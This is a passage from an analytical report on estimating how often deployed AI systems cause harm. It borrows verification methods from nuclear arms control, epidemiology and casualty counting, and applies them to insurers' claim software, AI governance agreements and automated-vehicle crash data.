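Even a legal right to inspect is little use without access. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month, and in July 2025 it told Iran that a check of its stock was overdue (IAEA, 2025). The agency had been unable to verify 440 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, according to an EU statement published by the bloc's diplomatic service, EEAS. In February 2026 Iran replied that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (IAEA, 2026). The Institute for Science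 and International Security (2026) reports that verification in Iran stopped altogether after 28 February, the first day of the war.

Remote sensors can monitor a suspected state without its permission. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization runs a worldwide network to detect nuclear explosions. Its stations pick up shock waves in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases (CTBTO, 2026). Governments learn the time, place, depth and size of a suspicious event within hours. Radioactive traces may arrive later and show that the explosion was nuclear. When complete, the network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, according to CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Map*. The network detected all six tests that North Korea has declared.

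The organisation also says that its network can miss explosions smaller than the equivalent of about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. This limit became important in February 2026, when the United States accused China of a secret test on 22 June 2020. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* quotes an American official who put the magnitude at about 2.75.

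On 6 February the CTBTO said that it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged test. Eleven days later it added that it had recorded two very small tremors, 12 seconds apart, but that they were far too weak for anyone to determine the cause from these data alone. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, found no sign in geological databases of a tremor at the test site. An outside expert told NPR (2026) that nobody could confirm or deny a test, and China called the accusation groundless. An inspection on the ground might settle the question, but the treaty allows one only after it enters into force, which requires nine more states, including the US and China, to ratify it.

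In the terms used for AI harms, r is close to 1 for explosions above 500 tonnes and unknown for much smaller ones. If the network detects nothing, that is therefore good evidence against a large test but weak evidence against a small one. Incident databases have no published detection limit, so an empty search result is hard to interpret. An analyst could estimate the limit by taking harms known from another source, such as court judgments, and checking what share of the minor and serious ones the databases contain.

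### The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak

Outsiders can sometimes identify the cause of an incident without a declaration, a sensor reading or a right to inspect. In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but American agencies suspected that spores had escaped from Compound 19, a closed military microbiology facility in the city. The KGB confiscated the hospital records, and an independent team could not investigate there until 1992.

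*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) starts with a government list of 68 dead people whose families were entitled to compensation. The researchers checked the list's completeness against other records. It included 41 of the 42 people diagnosed with anthrax at autopsy and 46 of the 48 deaths on various hospital lists. The two-list capture-recapture formula would give a total of about 70 deaths, though the sources were hardly independent. The researchers removed three people whose tissue samples did not support the diagnosis, then added an unidentified man and 11 survivors, for a total of 77 patients.

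They knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of these. Most lived or worked in the south of the city, but nine did neither. Relatives said that five of the nine had attended army reserve classes at Compound 32, next to Compound 19, in the first week of April. One family's diary showed that the classes began on Monday 2 April. The reservists went home every evening, so if they caught anthrax at the base, they must have caught it in the daytime that week.

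The researchers then mapped where each of the 66 patients had probably spent those days. Fifty-seven had been in a narrow zone about 4 km long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city, and three more lived in it. Sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 km away.

Weather records from the city's airport show that, between the start of the classes and the first recorded illness on 4 April, the wind blew along this line only on 2 April. In the rest of the month, fewer than 2% of reports showed wind from that direction, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Contaminated meat could not easily explain the location of the cases downwind, or the autopsy evidence that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. Meselson and colleagues concluded that spores had escaped from the facility during the day on 2 April.

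They could calculate a rate of harm for some of the people exposed. At a ceramics factory in the zone, 18 of about 1,500 daytime workers fell ill, or 1.2%. But they could not say how often the anthrax facility had accidents, because nobody outside knew how many days it had handled anthrax safely. Their estimates of the amount released ranged from a few milligrams to nearly a gram, depending on how deadly they assumed each spore to be.

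The pattern of cases did not show what had gone wrong inside the facility either. Infection Control Today later attributed the release to a faulty filter, in an account that also draws on Ken Alibek, a former Soviet scientist.

Old records also helped American intelligence. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, after newspapers reported the outbreak, analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring of 1979. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19. Nobody had recognised these as evidence of an accident at the time, so the analysts could check only because the agencies had kept the material.

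### Yellow rain

Outside evidence about another suspected Soviet weapon proved misleading. In 1981 Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state, accused the Soviet Union of supplying a fungal poison to communist forces in Laos, Cambodia and Vietnam. Refugees had described several kinds of attack, including some in which a sticky yellow liquid fell from planes or helicopters. The US government said the attacks had killed more than 10,000 people, but a first United Nations investigation was inconclusive.

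Independent scientists, one of whom later led the Sverdlovsk study, examined samples of this "yellow rain" and found that they were honeybee droppings full of digested pollen. Large swarms of bees can release droppings in flight, so the refugees may have been telling the truth about yellow drops falling from the sky. The finding removed the main physical evidence for a yellow rain attack, but it does not rule out that some refugees had suffered other attacks.

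The samples were poor evidence because the same spots appear where nobody has attacked. Suppose investigators find yellow spots in 90% of the villages that report an attack. If the spots also appear in 90% of other villages in the same season, they are no evidence of an attack. If they appear in only 9% of other villages, they are ten times as common where people report attacks, and the allegation deserves much more attention. Investigators who sample only villages that report attacks cannot tell which is true.

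In Sverdlovsk the researchers had a nearly complete list of the dead, and the rival explanations predicted different geographic patterns of deaths. An analyst who collects an insurer's strangest refusals and blames its software has evidence more like that in the yellow rain case, since tired clerks may produce refusals just as strange. A refusal that arrives two seconds after a patient submits a 200-page file is better evidence that software produced it, because no clerk could have read the file in that time.

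### Counterparts for AI systems in use

A mistaken AI decision produces no seismic signal, as an underground nuclear test does, and it seldom leaves evidence as clear as the 1979 anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk did. Sensors can measure how much electricity a data centre uses, but that amount does not depend on whether the AI's decisions are right. Outsiders also rarely have even a formal right to inspect the system.

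Software changes quickly too. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, discusses the "software update problem", in which an operator can pass an inspection and then change the system. More frequent updates require much more inspection. Suppose an insurer makes 12,000 decisions a year, and a regulator wants a 95% chance of catching a software version that falsifies 1% of its records. If the version stays the same all year, the regulator needs to check 296 records. If the insurer installs a new version every month, the regulator needs to check 259 records a month, or 3,108 a year.

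Some parts of arms control nevertheless have plausible counterparts.

| Arms control | Counterpart for an AI system | What it could supply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared inventory | Signed log of every decision | Exposure (E) | The operator may use the system outside the log |
| Random inspection | Random check of logged decisions | Error rate | Reviewers need to know the right answer |
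| Remote sensors | Letters, complaints and court files collected independently | Signs of decisions missing from the log | Unknown chance of detection |
| Defectors and intelligence | Protected disclosures by staff | Hidden rules and ignored warnings | Depends on who speaks up |

A log is useful only if the operator cannot rewrite it after a scandal. Harack and colleagues describe a method for AI systems in data centres. For each use of the system, the operator gives the verifier a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes the contents of a record without revealing them, much like the hash investigators compute for a video file. The verifier chooses which records to examine only after receiving the codes, so the operator cannot alter those records in advance.

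An insurer could send a regulator such codes every evening. If the regulator later asked for 259 records, any the insurer had since altered would no longer match their codes. The regulator could not use the codes to detect a record that was false from the start, or a refusal that never entered the log. To look for missing refusals, the regulator could collect refusal letters from patients and hospitals. If 300 letters all matched entries in the log, the regulator could estimate, using the rule of three, that no more than about 1% of refusals were missing. This assumes that patients whose refusals the insurer left out are as likely as others to hand over their letters.

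Commitments might also suit armed forces, because they allow events to be recorded now and disclosed later. Harack and colleagues discuss an older proposal under which a military would log how it used AI-enabled weapons, publish only the codes, and reveal the records years later. The codes can also hide how many devices are in use. The logging needs no speculative technology. Checking the records against the laws of war without revealing secrets is harder, and nobody has an automated way to do it.

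The proposal concerns weapons with AI on board, but the same idea could apply to a targeting aid such as Maven. If the Pentagon had deposited codes for Maven's logs on the day of the Minab strike, outsiders could have been confident that any logs released after the long delay were the originals. They would still not have known from the codes alone what the software recommended.

Protected disclosures need the least technology, and much of what outsiders know about Lavender came from six officers who talked to a journalist. Their value as a systematic check depends on how many people know the secret. If each of them independently has a 2% chance of reporting it to a safe channel, the chance that at least one does is 87% with 100 people but only 10% with five. A nationwide policy of cutting off nursing care is therefore much easier to discover this way than a change that two engineers make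 to a risk score. Disclosures are also a selected sample of problems, so they can reveal what kind of error to look for but not how often it occurs.

### Proposals for verifying AI agreements

Most recent proposals are instead meant to let rival states check each other's development of the most powerful AI models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by researchers at the American research institute RAND, divides the task much as the IAEA does. A verifier has to confirm that the declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones.

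They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle do the whole job:

- security features built into AI chips, which could log what the chips do
- devices on the cables between chips, which could compare the traffic with the declared work
- sensors such as power meters, which could show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing
- programmes for whistleblowers
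- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work.

The three methods that rely on people could start soonest, though it is unclear how well they would work. The technical methods still need a lot of research, and Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could evade them until that research is done.

A verification system is about as strong as its weakest part, since a cheat will choose the easiest route. If inspectors have a 99% chance of catching a violation in a declared data centre but a 30% chance of finding a hidden centre, a careful cheat faces a 30% chance of being caught. Likewise, perfect checks on the decisions in an insurer's log achieve little if staff can run the software on an unlogged laptop.

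The RAND-led proposal concentrates on training and computing power, and covers model use only above a threshold of thousands of advanced chips running for several months. Above that threshold, a verifier could test whether a company deployed the model it had declared, with the required safeguards. Baker and colleagues say their methods would not necessarily catch violations by small models or in small deployments. A small deployment's power use could fall within a meter's margin of error, and too few people would know about the deployment for whistleblowing to be dependable.

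This leaves out most of the systems that affect individuals. A tool that compares patients with a database, or matches faces with a watchlist, presumably needs far fewer than thousands of advanced chips. The rules might cover a large language model inside a targeting aid because of how a company trained it, but the few thousand queries that helped choose targets would be far too small a use to detect.

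Harack and colleagues go further into behaviour in use. Their random checks could show that only approved models had run in a data centre, that a model had refused forbidden topics, or that only authorised people had used a sensitive function. They consider this generally harder than verifying training, for several reasons:

- people use models in many places and on many kinds of equipment
- the records contain more private and secret information
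- even a small amount of use can be dangerous, so a verifier may have to examine a large share of it
- most methods of proving that a particular model gave a particular answer are many times slower than producing the answer.

They think a crash programme could make a few key data centres verifiable in about a year, and that wider coverage would take one to three years of intense work. They expect verification of AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after five years of serious effort.

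Even these checks on use test whether an operator followed a rule, not whether the model's answer was correct. Harack and colleagues point out that the same output can be acceptable in one setting and a violation in another. For example, a security researcher and a criminal may ask a model to find the same flaw in a program. Similarly, a verified record could prove that an approved model had recommended 14 days of nursing care, but only a doctor who examined the case could judge whether the patient needed 30.

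Work from 2026 has still focused mostly on development. Krawec assessed whether 24 IAEA tools could be used to check model development and computing power. She rated a public database of open-source information as the most feasible, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. She considered a compulsory inventory of data-centre hardware much less feasible, since no international body has the power to demand one. She also suggests voluntary reporting of incidents and known misuse, which would add to R, the count of recorded cases, though companies would choose what to report.

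Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* likewise argues for tools that would let the two countries slow automated AI development without trusting each other. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* reports that a brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board defines verification in terms of a system's training, capabilities and safety tests. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, an account of a February 2026 workshop, discusses independent verification organisations, private bodies that would assess AI systems by their outcomes. If these bodies had access to logs and drew their own random samples, they could measure error rates directly.

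Checking ordinary civilian systems does not require most of the technology in these proposals. States worry about hidden data centres and tampered chips because a rival government may spend billions on deception. A regulator that wants to know how often an insurer's software is wrong mainly needs the legal power to demand records and choose the sample itself.

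## Combining the estimates for one system

An outsider who cannot demand an insurer's records can only estimate a rough range for each term of the equation. Suppose an insurer's software helps to decide claims. From two overlapping lists, an analyst estimates that there were between 270 and 720 wrongful refusals in a year, depending on the assumed dependence between the lists. Case files suggest that the software caused between 30% and 80% of them. From the insurer's customer numbers, the analyst estimates that the software handled between 200,000 and 400,000 claims.

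The total already allows for unrecorded cases, so it takes the place of R / r:

lowest rate = 0.3 × 270 / 400,000 ≈ 2 per 10,000 claims

highest rate = 0.8 × 720 / 200,000 ≈ 29 per 10,000 claims.

The highest rate is 14 times the lowest. Total harms and the attributable share each contribute a factor of about 2.7 to this range, and exposure contributes a factor of 2. The next table gives the range that would remain if the analyst could fix one term near the middle of its range.

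| Term settled | Remaining range per 10,000 claims | Highest / lowest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 to 28.8 | 14 |
| Total harms, at 440 | 3.3 to 17.6 | 5.3 |
| Attributable share, at 0.49 | 3.3 to 17.6 | 5.3 |
| Exposure, at 283,000 | 2.9 to 20.4 | 7.1 |

Exposure matters least, but it may be the best place to start, because the insurer could settle it by publishing one number. After that, a random sample of refusals would improve the estimates of both other terms. Suppose the insurer reveals that the software handled 300,000 claims and refused 30,000 of them. Reviewers check a random sample of 2,000 refusals and find 14 that were wrong because of the software. That is 0.7% of refusals, or 7 per 10,000 claims, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 12, which narrows the range from 14-fold to threefold.

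### Simulating the uncertainty

The rate can be as low as 2 or as high as 29 only if all three terms are at their limits at once, which is unlikely if the terms' errors are unrelated. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a random value for each term, calculates the rate, and repeats this perhaps 100,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form an interval.

The analyst first has to choose a probability distribution for each term. One option is to treat ranges of equal percentage width as equally likely, so a total between 300 and 330 is as likely as one between 600 and 660. Mengesha and colleagues instead use log-normal distributions, which are bell curves on a logarithmic scale.

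| Assumptions | Interval per 10,000 claims |
|---|---|
| Limits only, no probabilities | 2.0 to 28.8 |
| Equal percentage steps equally likely, errors unrelated | 3.2 to 18 |
| Log-normal, each range covering 95% of values, errors unrelated | 3.5 to 17 |
| Equal percentage steps, total harms and attributable share rising together | 2.6 to 22 |

The median is 7.6 in all three simulations. A simulation also gives the probability that the rate falls in any given range. For example, a regulator might investigate rates above 10 per 10,000. The probability that this insurer's rate is above 10 is 28% under the second row's assumptions and 25% under the third's.

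The result depends little on the shape of the distribution here and more on the assumption that the errors are unrelated. For example, the software may mostly refuse cheap prescriptions, which patients seldom contest. If there are many more of these refusals than the analyst estimated from the lists, the analyst has underestimated both the total and the software's share of it.

A simulation cannot correct a range that is wrong. If the software caused only 10% of the wrongful refusals, the rate would be about 1.6 per 10,000, below every interval in the table. Mengesha and colleagues say they have no formal method for choosing the width of their distributions. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the widths come from experts' judgements, which can also be too confident.

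A simulation can also show where the uncertainty comes from. In the second row, total harms and attribution each account for 40% of the variance in the logarithm of the rate, and exposure for 20%. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) had a similar result with four factors, which contributed about equally. In such cases, improving only one estimate usually leaves much of the uncertainty.

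### Independent sources and repeated ones

Several sources are better evidence than one only if each could have been wrong independently of the others. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that an insurer's software has begun to refuse every claim for a certain drug. Each source would report such a change 80% of the time if it had happened and 20% of the time if it had not. One report raises the chance to 50%, a second independent report to 80%, and a third to 94%. If the later sources copied the first, the chance stays at 50%.

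Sources that look separate can be copies of one another. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general announced separate lawsuits against OpenAI on the same day. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, point out that the states share counsel and that large passages of the complaints are identical. An analyst should treat the shared passages as one source and count a state separately only for its own victims or documents.

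Companies can also report the same event twice. General Motors and its robotaxi subsidiary, Cruise, both reported each Cruise crash. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reduced 1,692 federal reports on automated cars to 977 incidents.

Even a careful reader may repeat the operator's version of events. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model read crash accounts written by operators of automated cars. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified it as the striking car in only 7. Adding more readers might not correct this error, because people who read the same accounts could all make it.

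Two comparisons of Waymo's cars with human drivers support each other, though not completely. Teoh and colleagues used crash reports and found that, per mile, driverless Waymos had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Di Lillo and colleagues used insurance claims and found 88% fewer for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. If Waymo had left a crash out of its federal reports, the other driver could still have made a claim. But both comparisons rely on Waymo's own mileage figures. False mileage could explain the whole 68% only if Waymo had driven less than a third of the miles it reported, which is hard to believe.

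### Floors, ranges and refusals to estimate

An analyst who distrusts most of the assumptions can still publish a lower bound. The two insurance lists contain 180 different refusals. If documents show that the software caused 40 of them, the error rate is at least 40 / 400,000, or 1 per 10,000 claims, as long as the 40 cases are genuine and the software handled no more than 400,000 claims. Mengesha and colleagues also use a lower bound in their simulations, by excluding any total below the number of cases on record. This bound changes the result noticeably only when the record is nearly complete.

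A published range should come with the assumptions behind it. For the insurer, an analyst could write that the rate is between 2 and 29 per 10,000 claims, and probably between 3 and 18 if the errors in the three terms are unrelated. Giving the results under other assumptions also helps. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a ladder of methods that Paté-Cornell proposed in 1996, which runs from identifying only the worst case to presenting a family of curves that give both the probability of each level of harm and the confidence in those probabilities.

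Sometimes the analyst should publish a count but no rate. For wrongful arrests after mistaken face matches in the US, that count could be the ten cases the American Civil Liberties Union had documented by the end of 2024. The analyst should also say which number is missing, in this case the number of face recognition searches by state and local police, so that readers know what to ask for.

### What each borrowed practice contributes

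| Practice | What it needs | Term it informs | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source investigation | Public footage, posts or documents, and many hours per case | R, sometimes *a* | Harms without witnesses never get a case file |
| Incident databases | Press coverage or a legal duty to report | R for many systems at once | Counts follow publicity, and one event may appear twice |
| Casualty estimation | Overlapping lists of identifiable cases, or a random survey | r and the total number of harms | The lists depend on each other or all miss the same people |
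| Arms-control verification | A declared record of uses and a right to sample it | E, and the error rate if reviewers know the right answers | The operator leaves uses out of the record |

None of these practices is mainly a way to estimate *a*. For that, an analyst usually needs a comparison group or the operator's logs.

### How operators respond

Operators can make all of these estimates harder by withholding data. In March 2026, Tesla asked NHTSA in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* to keep material on eight reported crashes secret. Two months later, Tesla released descriptions of its 17 robotaxi crashes, which showed that a remote human operator was driving in at least two of them, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. The software was driving in at most 15. It may still have contributed to the other two, since the cars had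 needed help before the remote operators took over.

Electrek (2026) later reported a third such crash, in Houston. Tesla doesn't disclose how often remote operators step in, so outsiders know of three crashes but can't calculate a rate per intervention. They still shouldn't assume the worst about everything a company withholds, since the crash descriptions Tesla had withheld turned out to be mostly in its favour.

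Another response is to define incidents narrowly. In a June 2026 letter, Senator Markey's office objected that Tesla counts a crash against Full Self-Driving only if the system was on in the five seconds before impact, whereas NHTSA uses 30 seconds. If the system was on in the 30 seconds before 100 crashes, but the driver had switched it off more than five seconds before impact in 20 of them, Tesla's rule would count 80. The letter also says Tesla compared crashes that set off airbags in its own cars with federal figures for crashes that required a tow truck, a broader category that includes many milder ones.

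Regulators also change what companies must report. Since June 2025, companies have not had to report most crashes in which another vehicle hits an automated car and causes no more than $1,000 of damage. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that such reports are less likely to help it find defects. The change is reasonable for that purpose, but the number of recorded crashes will fall even if the cars drive as before. To compare years, an analyst has to apply the new threshold to the old reports. NHTSA also declined to collect mileage, saying the reports are not meant for "apples-to-apples" comparisons.

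Operators may also settle cases privately. In January 2026, Google and the chatbot maker Character.AI agreed to settle lawsuits from families in several states who said that chatbots had harmed their children. The court documents did not give the terms (Jamaica Gleaner, *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit alleging chatbot pushed teen*, 2026). Tesla reached a confidential settlement over a fatal 2023 Autopilot crash in California, avoiding a jury trial. The OECD's incident monitor still lists the case, as *Tesla Settles Fatal Autopilot Crash Lawsuit in California* (2026).

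A settlement like this leaves R unchanged but removes a chance to learn about *a*, because no expert testifies in public about what the software did. It is not an admission of fault, so an analyst should keep the case in the count and treat its cause as unknown. Settlements that companies reach before anyone files a lawsuit are a bigger problem for the count, because outsiders may never hear of those cases.

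### The missing human baseline

Operators can also fairly object to outside estimates on the grounds that people make mistakes too. With values near the middle of each range, the insurer wrongly refuses about 16 claims per 10,000, and the software causes about 8 of these. Patients are better off with the software if clerks working alone used to wrongly refuse 20 per 10,000, but worse off if the clerks' rate was 10. An analyst who attributes harms case by case counts those the software caused but not those it prevented, so the fair comparison is between total rates with and without the software.

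Teoh and colleagues did this for Waymo. They read the description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, leaving aside the car's expensive sensors. Of 736 crashes, 159 met that standard, and 64 of these involved driverless Waymos. For human drivers, they used police-reported crashes and mileage from the same areas and years, excluding motorways because driverless Waymos did not use them.

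The 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, as Smart Cities Dive reported. Allowing for chance variation in the crash count, Waymo's rate was 60% to 76% lower than the human rate. The difference varied widely by city. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher.

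Analysts can make a more limited comparison without mileage data. In rear-end crashes, human-driven cars strike another vehicle as often as they are struck. Among the more serious rear-end crashes, Jang found that driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck, with a 95% interval of 5 to 23. This method uses the number of times a car is struck as a stand-in for exposure, so a car that brakes abruptly and gets struck more often would look better than it is.

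Teoh and colleagues' figures imply a similar ratio. Per mile, Waymo's cars rear-ended others 91% less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40% less often, so they rear-ended others 15 times for every 100 times they were rear-ended. But both results come from the same federal reports, so an error in those reports could affect both.

For the insurer, a good baseline would be a random sample of claims that clerks decided without the software, checked by the same reviewers to the same standard. Complaint records would be a worse baseline, because journalists and charities may look harder for a computer's mistakes than for a clerk's. An insurer that says its clerks were worse than the software presumably has figures on the clerks' mistakes and could publish them.
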